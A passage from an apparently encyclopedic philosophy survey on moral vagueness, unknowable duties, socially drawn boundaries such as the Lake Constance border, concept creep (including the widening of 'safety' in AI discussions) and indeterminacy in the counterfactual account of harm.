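A robust realist can instead appeal to reference magnetism. Perhaps "permissible" refers to a single natural property, and we are not perceptive enough to see exactly where it ends. Dougherty points out that this avoids a common complaint about epistemicism, that our linguistic habits are too messy to fix a precise cutoff. If orangutans form a natural kind with an exact boundary, our use of "orangutan" only needs to come close enough to pick out that kind, and the kind's boundary then determines where the word applies.

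Hawthorne calls this the *classical magnets* view. Dougherty presents it as an epistemic explanation of vagueness, but Hawthorne argues that by Williamson's standards the moral word would not be vague. A small change in how people used the word would not change what it referred to, so not knowing where the boundary lies would be like not knowing a rod's length to the nearest nanometre. Schoenfield agrees that a theory of ordinary moral ignorance is not a theory of moral vagueness.

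Hawthorne also warns that naturalness does not guarantee that a word's reference is stable. Consider a series of possible communities, each barely different from the next, that runs from one where "morally good" refers to moral goodness to one where it refers to being made of gorgonzola. However strongly moral goodness attracts the word, there must be two neighbouring communities where the word refers to moral goodness in one but not in the other. Someone who holds the classical magnets view therefore has to make the extra, though seemingly modest, assumption that we are not close to such a boundary.

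### Duties that nobody could know about

Suppose you have promised to be on time for an appointment and have to take a taxi. Dougherty asks how many cents you must be willing to spend. If there is an exact minimum, we can hardly imagine discovering it. He worries that such a fact could not guide anyone's action, and the ability to guide action is arguably part of the concept of an ethical fact. Schoenfield names Bernard Williams and Judith Jarvis Thomson among the philosophers who reject unknowable moral facts for this kind of reason.

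Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* gives a more exact version of the objection, which Hawthorne quotes. Something is a reason for a person to act only if it could be part of a justification that she knows, or could come to know if her reasoning abilities were improved as far as possible. Constantinescu thinks the notion of a reason that could never be anyone's reason is almost empty.

Hawthorne answers that we can derive unknowable moral truths without assuming epistemicism. Darryl may look away for 1 second but not for 300, so by classical logic there is a last permissible second. But no human is in a position to know which second that is.

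Anyone who thinks we could identify the last second can measure the looks in nanoseconds instead. The argument does not use words such as "sharp" or "determinately", so a theorist cannot avoid it by reinterpreting those words. Hawthorne notes that supervaluationists, like epistemicists, are committed to the conclusion. So are Barnes and Williams, since their model of ontic vagueness keeps classical logic. They can say it is unsettled *which* truth we are missing, but they still have to accept that we are missing one.

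Rejecting classical logic can help, though not every alternative removes hidden boundaries. Intuitionists accept that one more second cannot always be permissible, but they do not infer that there is a last permissible second, because they do not think that a false generalization always has a counterexample. Hawthorne complains that Dougherty and Constantinescu neither adopt this logic nor offer another. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, argues that nonclassical theories of meaning also imply unknowable boundaries for vague words. He thinks that such boundaries can be avoided, but only with a different theory of meaning.

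Hawthorne also defends unknowable duties. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a person can act for a reason only if she knows it. Then if Darryl cannot know that a 35-second look at his phone is too long, he cannot put the phone away for that reason. But he can know that there is a significant chance that the look is too long, worry about this, and take precautions. And if a superior being told him that such a look was impermissible, he would have a straightforward reason to avoid it.

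Constantinescu's constraint may not exclude Williamson's cutoffs. It requires only that a person could know her reasons if her reasoning were maximally improved, and Williamson allows that a sufficiently powerful mind might know the cutoffs. The constraint counts more clearly against Sorensen, whose cutoffs no mind could discover. This objection therefore has little force against a realist unless she holds that ordinary humans must be able to know every duty. A realist who holds this and also admits that nobody can identify the last permissible second has to give up a standard rule of inference.

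### Whether a nanosecond can make a large moral difference

Constantinescu also objects that an exact limit would separate two looks that differ by a nanosecond, making one permissible and the other not. He thinks it would be unjust to praise Darryl for one and blame him for the other. He supports this with the general principle that if one family of properties depends on another, things cannot differ greatly in the first without differing greatly in the second.

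Hawthorne rejects the principle with the example of fifty perfectly flat tabletops and fifty others with tiny imperfections. The matter in the two groups is arranged almost identically, but only the tabletops in the first group are perfectly flat. As in the previous argument, the existence of two such similar cases follows from classical logic, so he does not think epistemicists in particular have to explain it.

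However, he thinks the objection raises an important question about how moral importance changes along a sorites series. Let *b*(*t*) be how much blame Darryl deserves for a look of *t* seconds. If *b* is continuous, for any amount of blame, however small, a sufficiently small change in the length of the look changes the blame by less than that amount. A graph of *b* would pass the limit of permissibility as an unbroken curve. If *b* is not continuous, blame might rise suddenly right after the limit.

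Hawthorne considers several claims of this form. Perhaps a person's moral worth varies continuously with the physical facts, or the meaningfulness of a life does, or the value of a moment in history. These claims avoid the difficult question of what counts as a "small" difference in both seconds and blame. They are also compatible with a sharp line between right and wrong, just as a car can accelerate smoothly and still pass the speed limit at an exact moment.

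The claims are surprising when applied to love and death. A person who loves nobody seems to have a much less valuable life than someone who loves, other things being equal. But "love" is vague, and we can imagine a continuous series of lives from one to the other. If the exact boundary is no more significant than the points near it, it is hard to see why value should drop there. The same problem arises for the boundary between life and death. Hawthorne allows that consciousness may be an exception, because its last moment could be a special point in reality even if the physical change is tiny.

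How one explains the boundary of permissibility therefore affects how much importance to give it. On the classical magnets view, the boundary marks a real division, so a sudden jump in blame there would be natural. On Williamson's view, the word "permissible" could easily have marked a slightly different boundary, which makes it more attractive to think that blame changes gradually. A robust realist who adopts Williamson's epistemicism still gets a single sharp boundary, but has less reason to think that crossing it matters much. Dougherty accordingly suggests that epistemicists should attach less importance to whether an act counts as permissible.

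Someone might defend sudden jumps in which attitudes are fitting by saying that the point of calling people evil is that they deserve markedly different attitudes from everyone else. Hawthorne thinks this is possible, but only if what counts as a "fitting" attitude shifts whenever the boundary of "evil" does. He doubts this because of the example of a person who has always wanted a fantastic kitchen, and whose kitchen slowly improves until a little extra sparkle makes it fantastic. It would be silly for her to think that she missed the exact moment when a sudden jump in pride was fitting. The parents of someone who slowly becomes evil seem to be in a similar position.

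Even if the moral status of Darryl's conduct changes abruptly at his limit, the change need not be large. When he barely exceeds the limit, he does not know it, and this is less bad than knowingly doing wrong. When he barely stays within it, he still takes a risk, and he may lack a stable disposition to look after his daughter properly. The case for praising him in one case and condemning him in the other is therefore weak on either view. Hawthorne notes that this answer would not help a theologian who thinks that everyone must go to either heaven or hell.

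### The choice for robust realists

Hawthorne's reply to Schoenfield leaves robust realists with four main options:

- Accept ontic vagueness. On the Barnes–Williams model, this still leaves a last permissible second and truths that no human can know.
- Accept sharp hidden lines. If Williamson's account explains why they are hidden, the moral words are shifty. If the words are stable, the ignorance may not be vagueness at all.
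- Deny that there is moral vagueness. Everything that looks like moral vagueness then needs another explanation.
- Give up robust realism. The theory that replaces it then needs its own explanation of moral vagueness.

Sud's account is another option for those willing to accept many precise moral properties. The second and third options overlap, since a realist who believes in one natural but hidden line can describe her view as denying moral vagueness.

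Few philosophers deny that morality appears vague, though Ronald Dworkin held that every legal question has a determinate answer and later extended this to ethics. Constantinescu replies that moral words have all the usual symptoms of vagueness. "Wrong" seems vague in a case Constantinescu takes from Sorensen, in which drawing 5,000 millilitres of blood from a person for tests is wrong but drawing 1 millilitre is not. An opponent of moral vagueness can still say that there is an exact limit we don't know, but a plausible limit is much harder to name here than for "honest", where a strict Kantian might put the cutoff at the first lie.

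### Disagreement and the dilemma for non-naturalists

Some realists welcome moral vagueness because it may explain why moral disagreements last so long. Critics of realism say that if there were moral facts, careful people should eventually agree about them. Russ Shafer-Landau replies that some disputes have no uniquely correct verdict, so even ideal thinkers might not agree. Derek Parfit suggests that people who disagree about whether an act is wrong may mistakenly assume that it must be either wrong or not wrong, and might often stop disagreeing if they gave up this assumption.

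This explanation covers only part of moral disagreement. It fits a dispute about abortion at 150 days better than a dispute between someone who thinks abortion after one day is clearly wrong and someone who thinks it is clearly permissible. An epistemicist can instead say that people disagree about borderline cases because the answer is hidden.

Constantinescu argues that Shafer-Landau's own type of realism, *non-naturalism*, cannot accommodate vagueness. Non-naturalists hold that moral properties are independent of our minds and that we cannot reduce them to natural properties, such as causing pain. They also hold that moral facts depend on natural facts and are reasons for action in themselves. Constantinescu imagines a therapist, Abe, who has promised to spend the weekend with his family when a desperate patient calls. Abe clearly may see the patient for one hour and clearly may not for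 eight. If two hours is a borderline case, the non-naturalist has to say that the property of permissibility is either vague or sharp.

Suppose first that the property of being permissible is vague. If its borderline region depends on how speakers use words, the property is not fully independent of our minds. Alternatively, it may cover an open-ended range of precise properties, as "blue" covers many exact shades. Being permissible would then always go together with having one of these precise properties. If they are natural properties, a naturalist can say that being permissible is nothing more than having one of them. The non-naturalist can reply that the precise properties are themselves non-natural, but she has then accepted the other side of the dilemma, that moral reality is ultimately sharp.

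If moral properties are sharp, there may be a great many of them, which Constantinescu calls a "luxuriant metaphysics", or there may be a single hidden line. He thinks a hidden line conflicts either with the claim that moral facts are reasons, because nobody could know where the line is, or with the way moral facts depend on natural ones, because a difference of a nanosecond would matter too much.

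The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Hawthorne's replies answer much of the case against the hidden line, and the argument about ranges adds little to an older problem. If there can be no moral difference without a natural difference, then permissibility, vague or not, already applies in exactly the cases covered by some enormously long list of natural conditions. Non-naturalists have always had to say that two different properties can necessarily apply in the same cases. Barnes and Williams also do not treat a vague property as a range of precise ones, so a non-naturalist who adopts their model can avoid this step.

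### Whether naturalists and expressivists do better

Constantinescu thinks moral vagueness is less of a problem for naturalists. They can accept that permissibility is a loose cluster of natural properties and count it as real if it helps to explain people's behaviour. They do not mind if vagueness makes it reducible, because they already think it is. But a naturalist who lets ordinary usage decide where the cluster ends has to accept that a survey could answer some moral questions.

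Expressivists do not start from moral properties, so they do not have to say whether such properties are vague or sharp. Constantinescu suggests that they can explain borderline cases by ambivalence. Expressivists can say that we think it inappropriate to settle a hard moral case by stipulating an answer because we feel the force of considerations on both sides, and that we criticize people who are too opinionated to feel it. But ambivalence cannot be the whole explanation, since people can also feel torn about questions that have a clear answer.

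Gamester shows that the standard theories of vagueness are hard for expressivists to use. Modern expressivists usually accept *deflationism* about truth, the view that calling "Stealing is wrong" true amounts to saying that stealing is wrong. Suppose an expressivist says that "A 34-second look is wrong" is neither true nor false. By deflationism, saying that the sentence is not true commits her to saying that the look is not wrong. But then the sentence is false, which contradicts what she said. Degrees of truth do not help either, because saying that the sentence is true to degree 0.5 would amount to saying that the look is wrong to degree 0.5, and a look can be a borderline case of "wrong" without being moderately wrong.

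Expressivists also have trouble accommodating epistemicism. They typically explain the thought "I might be mistaken" in terms of what one would think if one were better informed or more coherent, which seems to allow for unknown moral truths but not unknowable ones. Williamson's explanation also requires words whose meanings shift easily with changes in use, whereas expressivists often defend their theory by claiming that moral words have stable meanings, so that communities with very different moral standards really disagree about what is wrong rather than talking past each other.

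Gamester's solution is to ask what it is to *think* that a moral question is indeterminate. Uncertainty is not enough, because you can be uncertain how much cash is in your wallet without thinking that the amount is vague. You also have to think that no investigation would resolve the question. For a realist this would not be enough either, since such a question may still have a hidden answer. An expressivist who rejects unknowable moral truths doesn't have to allow for hidden answers, so she can more easily than a realist treat the fact that no investigation would resolve a moral question as a mark of indeterminacy.

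## Boundaries that societies draw

Robust realists think the line between right and wrong does not depend on what anyone thinks or says. National borders, club membership and legal adulthood do depend on people, but once people have drawn a border, it is part of the world. If they leave it unfinished, the border itself may be unsettled, and not just the words for it, so vagueness that comes from people may also be vagueness in the world.

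### Boundaries with and without a decision

*Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries* (Smith and Varzi, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of boundary. A *bona fide* boundary, such as the surface of a tennis ball, is a physical gap or a difference in quality that exists without any human decision. A *fiat* boundary exists because people draw it, such as the line between the upper and middle femur in a surgical atlas, or a national border that follows no coast or river. Some things have both kinds, such as the North Sea, which has physical shores but meets the Atlantic at a line that people chose.

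Fiat boundaries matter, since people kill each other over national borders. They are also not wholly arbitrary, because terrain and military strategy limit where it makes sense to draw them. Smith and Varzi nevertheless hold that vagueness belongs only to the fiat world and is "a conceptual and semantic matter". On their view, a dune has unclear edges because the concept *dune* is vague, while the sand itself is precise. Fiat boundaries can also be sharp. The equator is one, and it has an exact mathematical definition. In *The Formal Ontology of Boundaries*, Smith and Varzi accordingly treat whether a boundary is crisp or indeterminate as a separate question from whether it is fiat.

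Smith and Varzi concede that, from the standpoint of physics, solid bodies are not continuous, so their smooth surfaces are fiat boundaries too. This makes the distinction less clear than it looks, but the contrast they need still holds, because a treaty can move a national border but not the molecules of a tennis ball.

### A border that nobody finished

Switzerland, Germany and Austria meet at Lake Constance. Most of the lake has no legally defined borders, according to *Technical boundary in the Lake Constance* (2025), a notice from swisstopo, the Swiss federal mapping office. *Lake Constance*, a travel guide from The German Way, adds that each country has its own opinion about where the borders run.

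Suppose a boat is in the middle of the lake. Someone who knew every treaty and spoke with perfect precision might still find nothing that settles whether the boat is in Switzerland. The three countries could settle it by signing a treaty, because the words of a treaty help to make a border. Mapmakers' words only describe the border, so making them more precise would not fill a gap left by the treaties.

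A sceptic can answer that nothing is unsettled, because there is no border in the middle of the lake and the boat is not in any of the three countries. Even if the boat's location is unsettled, the case may not involve vagueness, because the unsettled area could have sharp edges, as with the word "nice1". The lake would be a better example of vagueness if there were no last clearly Swiss metre on the boat's way out from a Swiss harbour.

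### From an open practice to an open fact

Richardson (2024), in *Social Construction and Indeterminacy*, gives a general argument that social facts can be unsettled. He assumes that social groups have membership conditions and that, for some groups, people's beliefs, intentions and agreements set those conditions. One of his examples is a philosophy club whose members decide that joining requires at least one philosophy class. To fill in the example, suppose that one class is also enough, and that Ana has taken only a logic course taught by mathematicians. The members' decision leaves it open whether that is a philosophy class. The argument then runs as follows:

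1. What makes someone a member of the club is having taken a philosophy class.
2. The judgements that set this condition leave it undecided whether Ana meets it.
3. If lines 1 and 2 are true, it is unsettled in reality whether Ana is a member.
4. It is therefore unsettled in reality whether Ana is a member.

Richardson defends line 3 by ruling out the alternatives. If it were settled that Ana is a member, it would also be settled that she meets the condition, since meeting it is what makes someone a member. But by line 2, it is undecided whether she meets the condition. By the same reasoning, it cannot be settled that she is not a member. He allows that facts do not always match the judgements behind them. Contradictory judgements, for instance, may not produce contradictory facts, and very unclear ones may fail to set any condition.

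A semantic theorist can reply that only the meaning of the word "member" is undecided. The club's decision fits several precise meanings of "philosophy class", some of which include the logic course, and the meaning of "member" changes with the one we choose. "Ana is a member if and only if she has taken a philosophy class" is therefore true on all of these meanings, but "Ana is a member" is true on only some. On this view, Ana took a logic course and the club made an imprecise decision, and there is no further fact in the world that could be unsettled.

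Richardson objects that this reply links the truth of two sentences but leaves out that the club's decision *makes* people members. He also argues that if vague judgements could not set membership conditions, people would set hardly any, because most of their judgements are vague. If vague judgements instead produced precise conditions, something would have to select one precise condition over its neighbours. A natural dividing line might do this, but there may not be exactly one nearby.

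The semantic theorist can escape the dilemma by saying that the club created several precise statuses at once, which differ only over people like Ana, and that nobody has settled which one the word "member" refers to. Sud's account of moral words also needed extra properties, but extra club statuses are easier to accept because nobody thinks club statuses are basic. Still, the members meant to create one status with one right to vote at meetings, and it is odd to tell them that they created several of each.

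Epistemicists have to say that Ana either is or is not a member, though nobody can know which. Richardson responds with examples of definitions that people left incomplete. Suppose a society counts as women those who have most of the properties of its paradigm woman, and as non-women those who have most of the properties of its paradigm non-woman. Someone may have most of neither set, and then there seems to be no hidden fact about whether that person counts as a woman. Similarly, H. L. A. Hart's rule "no vehicles in the park" does not settle whether roller skates are banned, because whoever made the rule did not have them in mind. An epistemicist can reply that such definitions create a third category with sharp edges, but would then be accepting that there is a gap and denying only that it is vague. Richardson's examples are therefore better evidence that some social facts are unsettled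 than that they are vague.

*Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) makes the opposite objection. The paper argues that if shared attitudes fix what belongs to a social category, people should have infallible knowledge of the category, which leaves no room for any vagueness. Since social categories plainly are vague, it concludes that shared attitudes do not fix what belongs to them. Experts do disagree about what counts as money, for example. The European Central Bank includes money market fund shares in its money supply figures, and the Bank of England does not. But people can know a rule infallibly even if it doesn't settle every case. The club's members can know exactly what they decided and know that they never considered logic courses. The objection is more serious for an epistemicist, who needs hidden facts about categories that people supposedly know completely.

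### Whether this counts as ontic vagueness

Clubs and borders, like adulthood, are not fundamental, so they fail the narrow test for ontic vagueness. They may still pass the broad test, which is not limited to fundamental facts. Ana's case passes if "member" refers to a single status with an unsharp boundary, but not if it is unsettled which of several precise statuses the word refers to. The broad test therefore does not settle the dispute with the semantic theorist, but it leaves open that the ontic theorist is right.

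Someone might refuse to apply even the broad test because they think that whatever depends on our minds is not part of the world in the relevant sense. Taylor (2023), in *Substantive Social Metaphysics*, argues against tying serious metaphysics to independence from minds and proposes explanatory power as the standard instead. Mason and Ritchie, in *Social Ontology*, reject three justifications for excluding social entities from metaphysics. These arguments show that social facts are a proper subject for metaphysics, but not that the world is the source of Ana's borderline status. The source looks semantic if we trace that status to the club's imprecise decision and ontic if we ask whether better descriptions would remove it, and both descriptions of the case can be correct.

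### Membership of races and genders

Most philosophical work on indeterminacy in the world concerns general metaphysics or physics. In *Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a report on a conference at St Andrews, Schirripa (2026) describes social metaphysics as still "conducting its initial scouting operations".

Race and gender are the standard examples. On one theory that Richardson discusses, races are cultural groups, and a person belongs to one by taking part in its way of life. Someone may share only some of a group's traditions, so it can be unsettled whether she shares enough to belong. On another theory, a person's gender depends on having enough sufficiently strong dispositions to behave in ways that the relevant group associates with that gender. Both the number and the strength of those dispositions can be borderline.

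In *The Metaphysics of gender is (Relatively) substantial*, Richardson (2023) argues that gender words, at least as philosophers use them, have no settled reference because of how the world is. He proposes that genders are substantial to the degree that they are determinate, so gender is relatively but not absolutely substantial. Meyenburg and Turcitu (2023) use borderline cases to criticize a theory on which people occupy social positions by receiving rights and obligations that their community accepts. If it is unsettled whether someone occupies a position, what she and others owe each other may also be unsettled.

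These conclusions depend on disputed theories of what race and gender are. The argument about Ana goes from unclarity in a membership condition to unclarity in membership itself, so we cannot use it to show that a particular person is a borderline member of a race until we know the right condition. Someone who bases gender on self-identification, for instance, will find different borderline cases from someone who bases it on behaviour.

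### What an age of majority settles

Institutions often cannot leave a case open, so they replace a vague condition with a sharp one. Suppose a country sets its age of majority at 18. Mia's last day as a minor is the day before her eighteenth birthday, and anyone can work out which day that is. The next day she is an adult who can vote and sign contracts. The legislature chose this boundary rather than discovering it, and courts and banks apply the rule it set.

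The rule determines Mia's legal status but not her maturity. Her judgement and self-control barely change overnight, and a mature sixteen-year-old is still a minor. Maturity also limits which rules make sense. Several ages in the late teens might be reasonable choices, but setting the age of majority at 5 would be a mistake, and the legislature could not correct it by declaring five-year-olds mature.

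A legal line can still change what people ought to do. A shopkeeper can check a customer's age instead of guessing whether she is mature enough to buy alcohol. But parents deciding whether to leave their seventeen-year-old alone for a week must still judge how mature he is. Whether relatives treat someone as a grown-up depends on social practice, which the law influences but does not control, so it can remain vague even after the legal question has an exact answer.

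Sharp lines, such as age limits, can treat two people born a day apart very differently. A legislature can avoid this by using a vague standard and leaving the verdict to judges. A British law of 1994 restricts loud open-air music at night if it is likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. Such a standard stays closer to what matters, but it makes verdicts harder to predict.

People can also draw a line for one purpose without drawing it for others. A contributor to the OpenStreetMap forum thread *Border in Lake Constance/Bodensee* explains that the countries around the lake have agreed on a "technical border", partly because areas in digital maps need closed boundaries. The map now shows this line, although international law still sets no border in the lake.

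### When the line moves

Boundaries also move without any official decision. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts such as abuse, trauma and prejudice. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) illustrates it with bullying. In the 1970s, the word referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. *Vertical* creep extended it to milder conduct, such as unrepeated or unintentional acts. *Horizontal* creep extended it to new kinds of conduct, such as shunning, and to new settings, such as workplaces and the internet.

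Suppose a teacher in 1975 said that leaving a girl out of every game was not bullying, and teachers today say that it is. Today's teachers may only be using the word more broadly, in which case the earlier teacher's claim was true in the older sense and the two generations do not really disagree. Or the school may have started punishing exclusion. That creates a new social fact, because the girl's classmates now break a rule that did not exist before, though what they do to her is no worse. Or researchers may have discovered that exclusion does lasting damage. In that case it was harmful all along, and anyone who thought otherwise in 1975 was mistaken.

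These changes often happen together, since a discovery gives people a reason to widen a word or rewrite a rule, but each needs different evidence. Old newspapers can show that a word has widened, and rulebooks can show that a practice has changed, but only evidence about children can show that exclusion harms them. A realist who thinks "harmful" is a stable word would add that small changes in usage cannot change which acts are harmful.

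Researchers can make discoveries even about things that exist only in societies. According to *Kinds Before Their Concepts* (2026), which asks how historians can describe social kinds before people recognized them, many such kinds can help explain events without anyone having attitudes about them. These kinds may still lack precise natural boundaries. *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries* (2021) accepts that social kinds exist but argues against the view that their boundaries are independent of our thought. Similarly, researchers could discover that exclusion harms children without discovering exactly how much exclusion counts as bullying.

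Vagueness makes vertical creep easier, because each extension can cover a case barely milder than the last. But sharp boundaries can also move, as when a parliament lowers the age of majority from 21 to 18, and a vague word can keep the same meaning for centuries.

### The widening of "safety"

Fearnley and Habli apply Haslam's idea to the word "safety" in discussions of AI. They start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. Engineers in this field usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and "harm to health" traditionally means physical injury or severe psychological damage.

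They argue that the concept has widened horizontally to include systemic injustices, such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy, and existential risks, such as humanity losing control of very advanced AI. For example, the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, listed biased outputs and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. The concept has also widened vertically to include milder effects on mental and emotional wellbeing, such as a chatbot user's growing dependence.

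The evidence for a change over time is limited. Fearnley and Habli compare one discipline's definition with recent documents about AI, many from other communities, and do not measure how the same speakers' usage changed. They acknowledge that their account also covers the shift in context from safety in general to AI safety. Some of what looks like creep may therefore be a difference between engineers and policymakers. Existential risk is also an awkward example of a new kind of harm, because human extinction is an extreme harm to human health. They reply that the category also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value.

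Not all of the widening is a change in the word's meaning, either. An institute that starts to test for bias has changed its practice, and researchers who find that heavy chatbot use can cause distress have learned something about harm. The harm may itself be new, since dependence on chatbots was impossible before they existed, and a word can come to cover new things without changing its meaning.

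Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is progress overall. It encourages developers to consider more of the ways their systems can hurt people, but it also causes disputes about what the field is for. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli recommend that researchers and policymakers state which conception of safety they are using. If a developer does this, its claim that a system is safe becomes easier to check, but the system may still cause harms that the definition leaves out.

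## Where a judgement of harm can lack a definite answer

If leaving a girl out of every game harmed her in 1975, it did so whatever her teachers called it. But whether it harmed her depends partly on what harm is. The most widely held theory is the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. Let *w*(actual) be how good a person's life as a whole is for her, and let *w*(without *e*) be how good it would have been if the event *e* had not occurred. Then:

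- *e* harms her if and only if *w*(actual) < *w*(without *e*).
- The size of the harm is *w*(without *e*) − *w*(actual).

On the counterfactual comparative account, if a cyclist's life is worth 70 after a crash and would otherwise have been worth 80, the crash did her 10 units of *overall* harm. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson 2018) gives the example of a rescuer who breaks your leg while saving your life. The rescuer harms you in one respect but probably benefits you overall. A painless death can also be harmful on this account, because the victim loses good years.

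Its best-known problem is preemption. Suppose someone breaks your nose with his fist, and if he hadn't, a baseball bat would have hit you and injured you even more. The inequality implies that the punch benefited you, which many people find plainly false. Rival accounts change the comparison or drop it:

- *Temporal accounts* compare the person's condition after the event with her condition before it. They count the punch as a harm. But a doctor who can only slow a terminal patient's decline leaves him worse off than before, and she has surely not harmed him. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends temporal comparison against such counterexamples and combines it with the idea that being badly off is itself a harm.
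- *Causal accounts* say that an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version with a historical baseline. If a bad state has to be bad in itself, causal accounts imply that painless killing is normally harmless.
- Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, say that to harm someone is to adversely affect her well-being, and they do not analyse "adversely affect" any further.

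Some cases are unclear because the theories give conflicting answers. In Johansson and Risberg's example, Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he would otherwise have given to Robin. The inequality implies that this decision harms Robin, but some philosophers say that Batman merely fails to benefit him. Johansson and Risberg think it may be most reasonable to suspend judgement. They count this in favour of their analysis, because it is just as unclear whether the decision adversely affects Robin's well-being. But the right theory may settle a case like this. Indeterminacy is harder to dismiss if it remains after we have chosen a theory, and on the comparative account every part of the inequality can be a source of it.

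### Who suffers the loss

The inequality applies only if there is someone whose life can go better or worse. Dougherty's zygote develops into a child, but there is no obvious millisecond at which its moral status rises above a cat's. If somebody destroys it halfway through that development, it may be unsettled whether there is yet anyone who could lose a future. It would then also be unsettled whether the act harms anyone, even if we know exactly what that future would have been. Someone who thinks the child is the same organism as the zygote may reply that the victim was there from the start.

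Both sides of the inequality must also concern the same person. In the earlier case, a massive trauma destroyed Bob's character, and Bill, who emerged from the treatment, may or may not be Bob. We can suppose that Bob would have died without the treatment and that Bill goes on to have thirty good years. The treatment then greatly benefited Bob if he is Bill, but Bob gained nothing from it if Bill is someone else. So if nothing settles whether Bill is Bob, the question of whether the treatment benefited Bob has no definite answer either.

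In another of Johansson and Risberg's cases, Betty creates a child, Bamm-Bamm, who has a good life but gets a lethal disease at ten and soon dies. Had she not created him, he would have had no life to compare with his actual one. Philosophers disagree about whether creating someone can harm him, so this may again be a gap in the theory rather than in the facts.

### How well off the person is

Even when it is clear who the person is, her level of well-being may not be. The comparative account can be combined with any theory of what makes a life go well, whether pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of good things. Most of these theories have to weigh one good against another. Suppose an operation ends a cook's migraines but dulls her sense of smell. If the relief outweighs the loss on every admissible weighting, she is determinately better off. If the relief outweighs the loss on some weightings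 but the loss outweighs the relief on others, it is indeterminate whether the operation harmed her overall. If the operation had killed her, the exact weights would hardly matter, so unsettled weights create indeterminacy only when the comparison is fairly close.

### What would have happened otherwise

The other side of the inequality concerns a future that never happened. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, describe Ruth, who is driving towards a junction where she plans to toss a coin. On heads, she will turn right and very probably find a treasure. On tails, she will turn left, and a gang will very probably kidnap and enslave her. She dies before she gets there. If the first future is worth 5 and the second is worth −5, her death either deprived her of 5 units or spared her a loss of 5. Neither future is closer to what actually happened, so the comparative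 account implies that it is indeterminate whether her death harmed her.

Pitcovski and Peet think this is acceptable in Ruth's case. But they argue that indeterminacy spreads to almost every case if the laws of nature are chancy, as they are on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. Suppose a woman dies at 20, and the four nearest futures in which she lives are worth 2, 4, 6 and −10. In the fourth, an extremely unlikely quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in agony for life. It is then indeterminate whether her death is a harm of 2, 4 or 6 units or a benefit of 10. Since nearly every event has a few extremely unlikely alternatives like this, almost nothing would be determinately harmful.

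Nobody tossed Ruth's coin, so there seems to be no hidden result. This makes the case look like indeterminacy in the world, although a semantic theorist can say that the word "nearest" does not pick out one future. The case is weaker evidence of vagueness, because nothing in it blurs the line between heads and tails.

One reply is that a single future is nearest as a matter of brute fact. This provides a definite answer but makes it unknowable. Pitcovski and Peet object that we could then never know that a genocide harmed its victims. More promising replies count only what happens in most of the nearest futures, or treat very untypical futures as more distant. The woman's death is then harmful, as it should be. The difficulty comes when what *actually* happens is untypical:

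1. A man's life is heading for a total value of −100. A process begins that would raise it to +150.
2. An event *E* stops the process. But *E* also leads, by an extraordinary fluke, to a life worth +200.
3. *E* benefits him by 200 − 150 = 50.
4. Suppose *E* had not occurred. His life would have been worth +150. In the typical futures near that one in which *E* does occur, there is no fluke, and his life is worth −100.
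5. The absence of *E* would therefore have benefited him by 150 − (−100) = 250.

His life is better with *E* than without it, yet *E*'s absence would have benefited him five times as much. Pitcovski and Peet say that introducing degrees of truth leads to a version of the same problem. Odd verdicts about flukes still seem easier to accept than doubts about whether early deaths are harmful, though Pitcovski and Peet deny that the problem arises only in marginal cases.

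The phrase "if the act had not been performed" can also be read in several ways. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) discusses Alastair Norcross's case of a woman who finds a desk with one hundred buttons. If she presses nothing, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 makes the agony slightly milder, button 98 makes it milder still, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it. She presses 99. The victim has benefited compared with what would have happened if she had done nothing or had never entered the room. Norcross thinks she has clearly harmed him, since she could have pressed 0, but Eggleston disputes this.

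We could instead ask what she would most likely have done otherwise, but this makes the verdict depend on her character. A violent man who chokes someone would count as benefiting his victim if he would otherwise have done something worse. Carlson adds that the inequality can be a bad guide to action. Suppose you can throw a dart at board 1, which pays $1,000, or board 2, which pays $100. If you hit board 1, a near miss would have hit its rim, which pays $1,200, whereas if you hit board 2, a miss would have paid nothing. The inequality therefore implies that hitting board 1 harms you and hitting board 2 benefits you, though you have no reason to aim for board 2.

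Norcross concludes that there are no basic facts of the form "this act harms this person". An act can be worse for someone than one alternative and better than another, and the conversation determines which alternative is relevant. Suppose Norcross's father leaves him half of an estate. He would have inherited all of it without a will, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. It is true to say that the will harms him when the conversation is about the money he expected, and that it benefits him when the conversation is about what he deserves. Eggleston objects that someone could then truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act harmful, and that was true, but the act was not harmful."

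On Norcross's view, whether an act harmed someone may have a definite answer once the conversation has fixed an alternative to compare the act with, so the view is not a theory of vagueness. If the conversation doesn't fix one, the answer is indeterminate. Eggleston stresses that people and courts need a definite answer about whether an act harmed someone, but this need doesn't guarantee that one exists.

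### How large a loss must be

Taken literally, the inequality makes every loss a harm. If a distant car horn deprives you of one second of sleep and makes your life slightly worse, it has harmed you. In ordinary conversation we ignore losses this small, which suggests a different condition: *w*(without *e*) − *w*(actual) > *k*, where *k* is the largest loss that does not count as a harm. No exact value of *k* seems right, so there would be borderline harms even if we knew everyone's well-being very precisely.

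We can avoid this vagueness by setting *k* at 0, but then we have to call trivial losses harms. A larger *k* has another drawback. If *k* is 5, ten events that each make someone 1 unit worse off leave her 10 units worse off in total, although none of them has harmed her.

### The self-torturer

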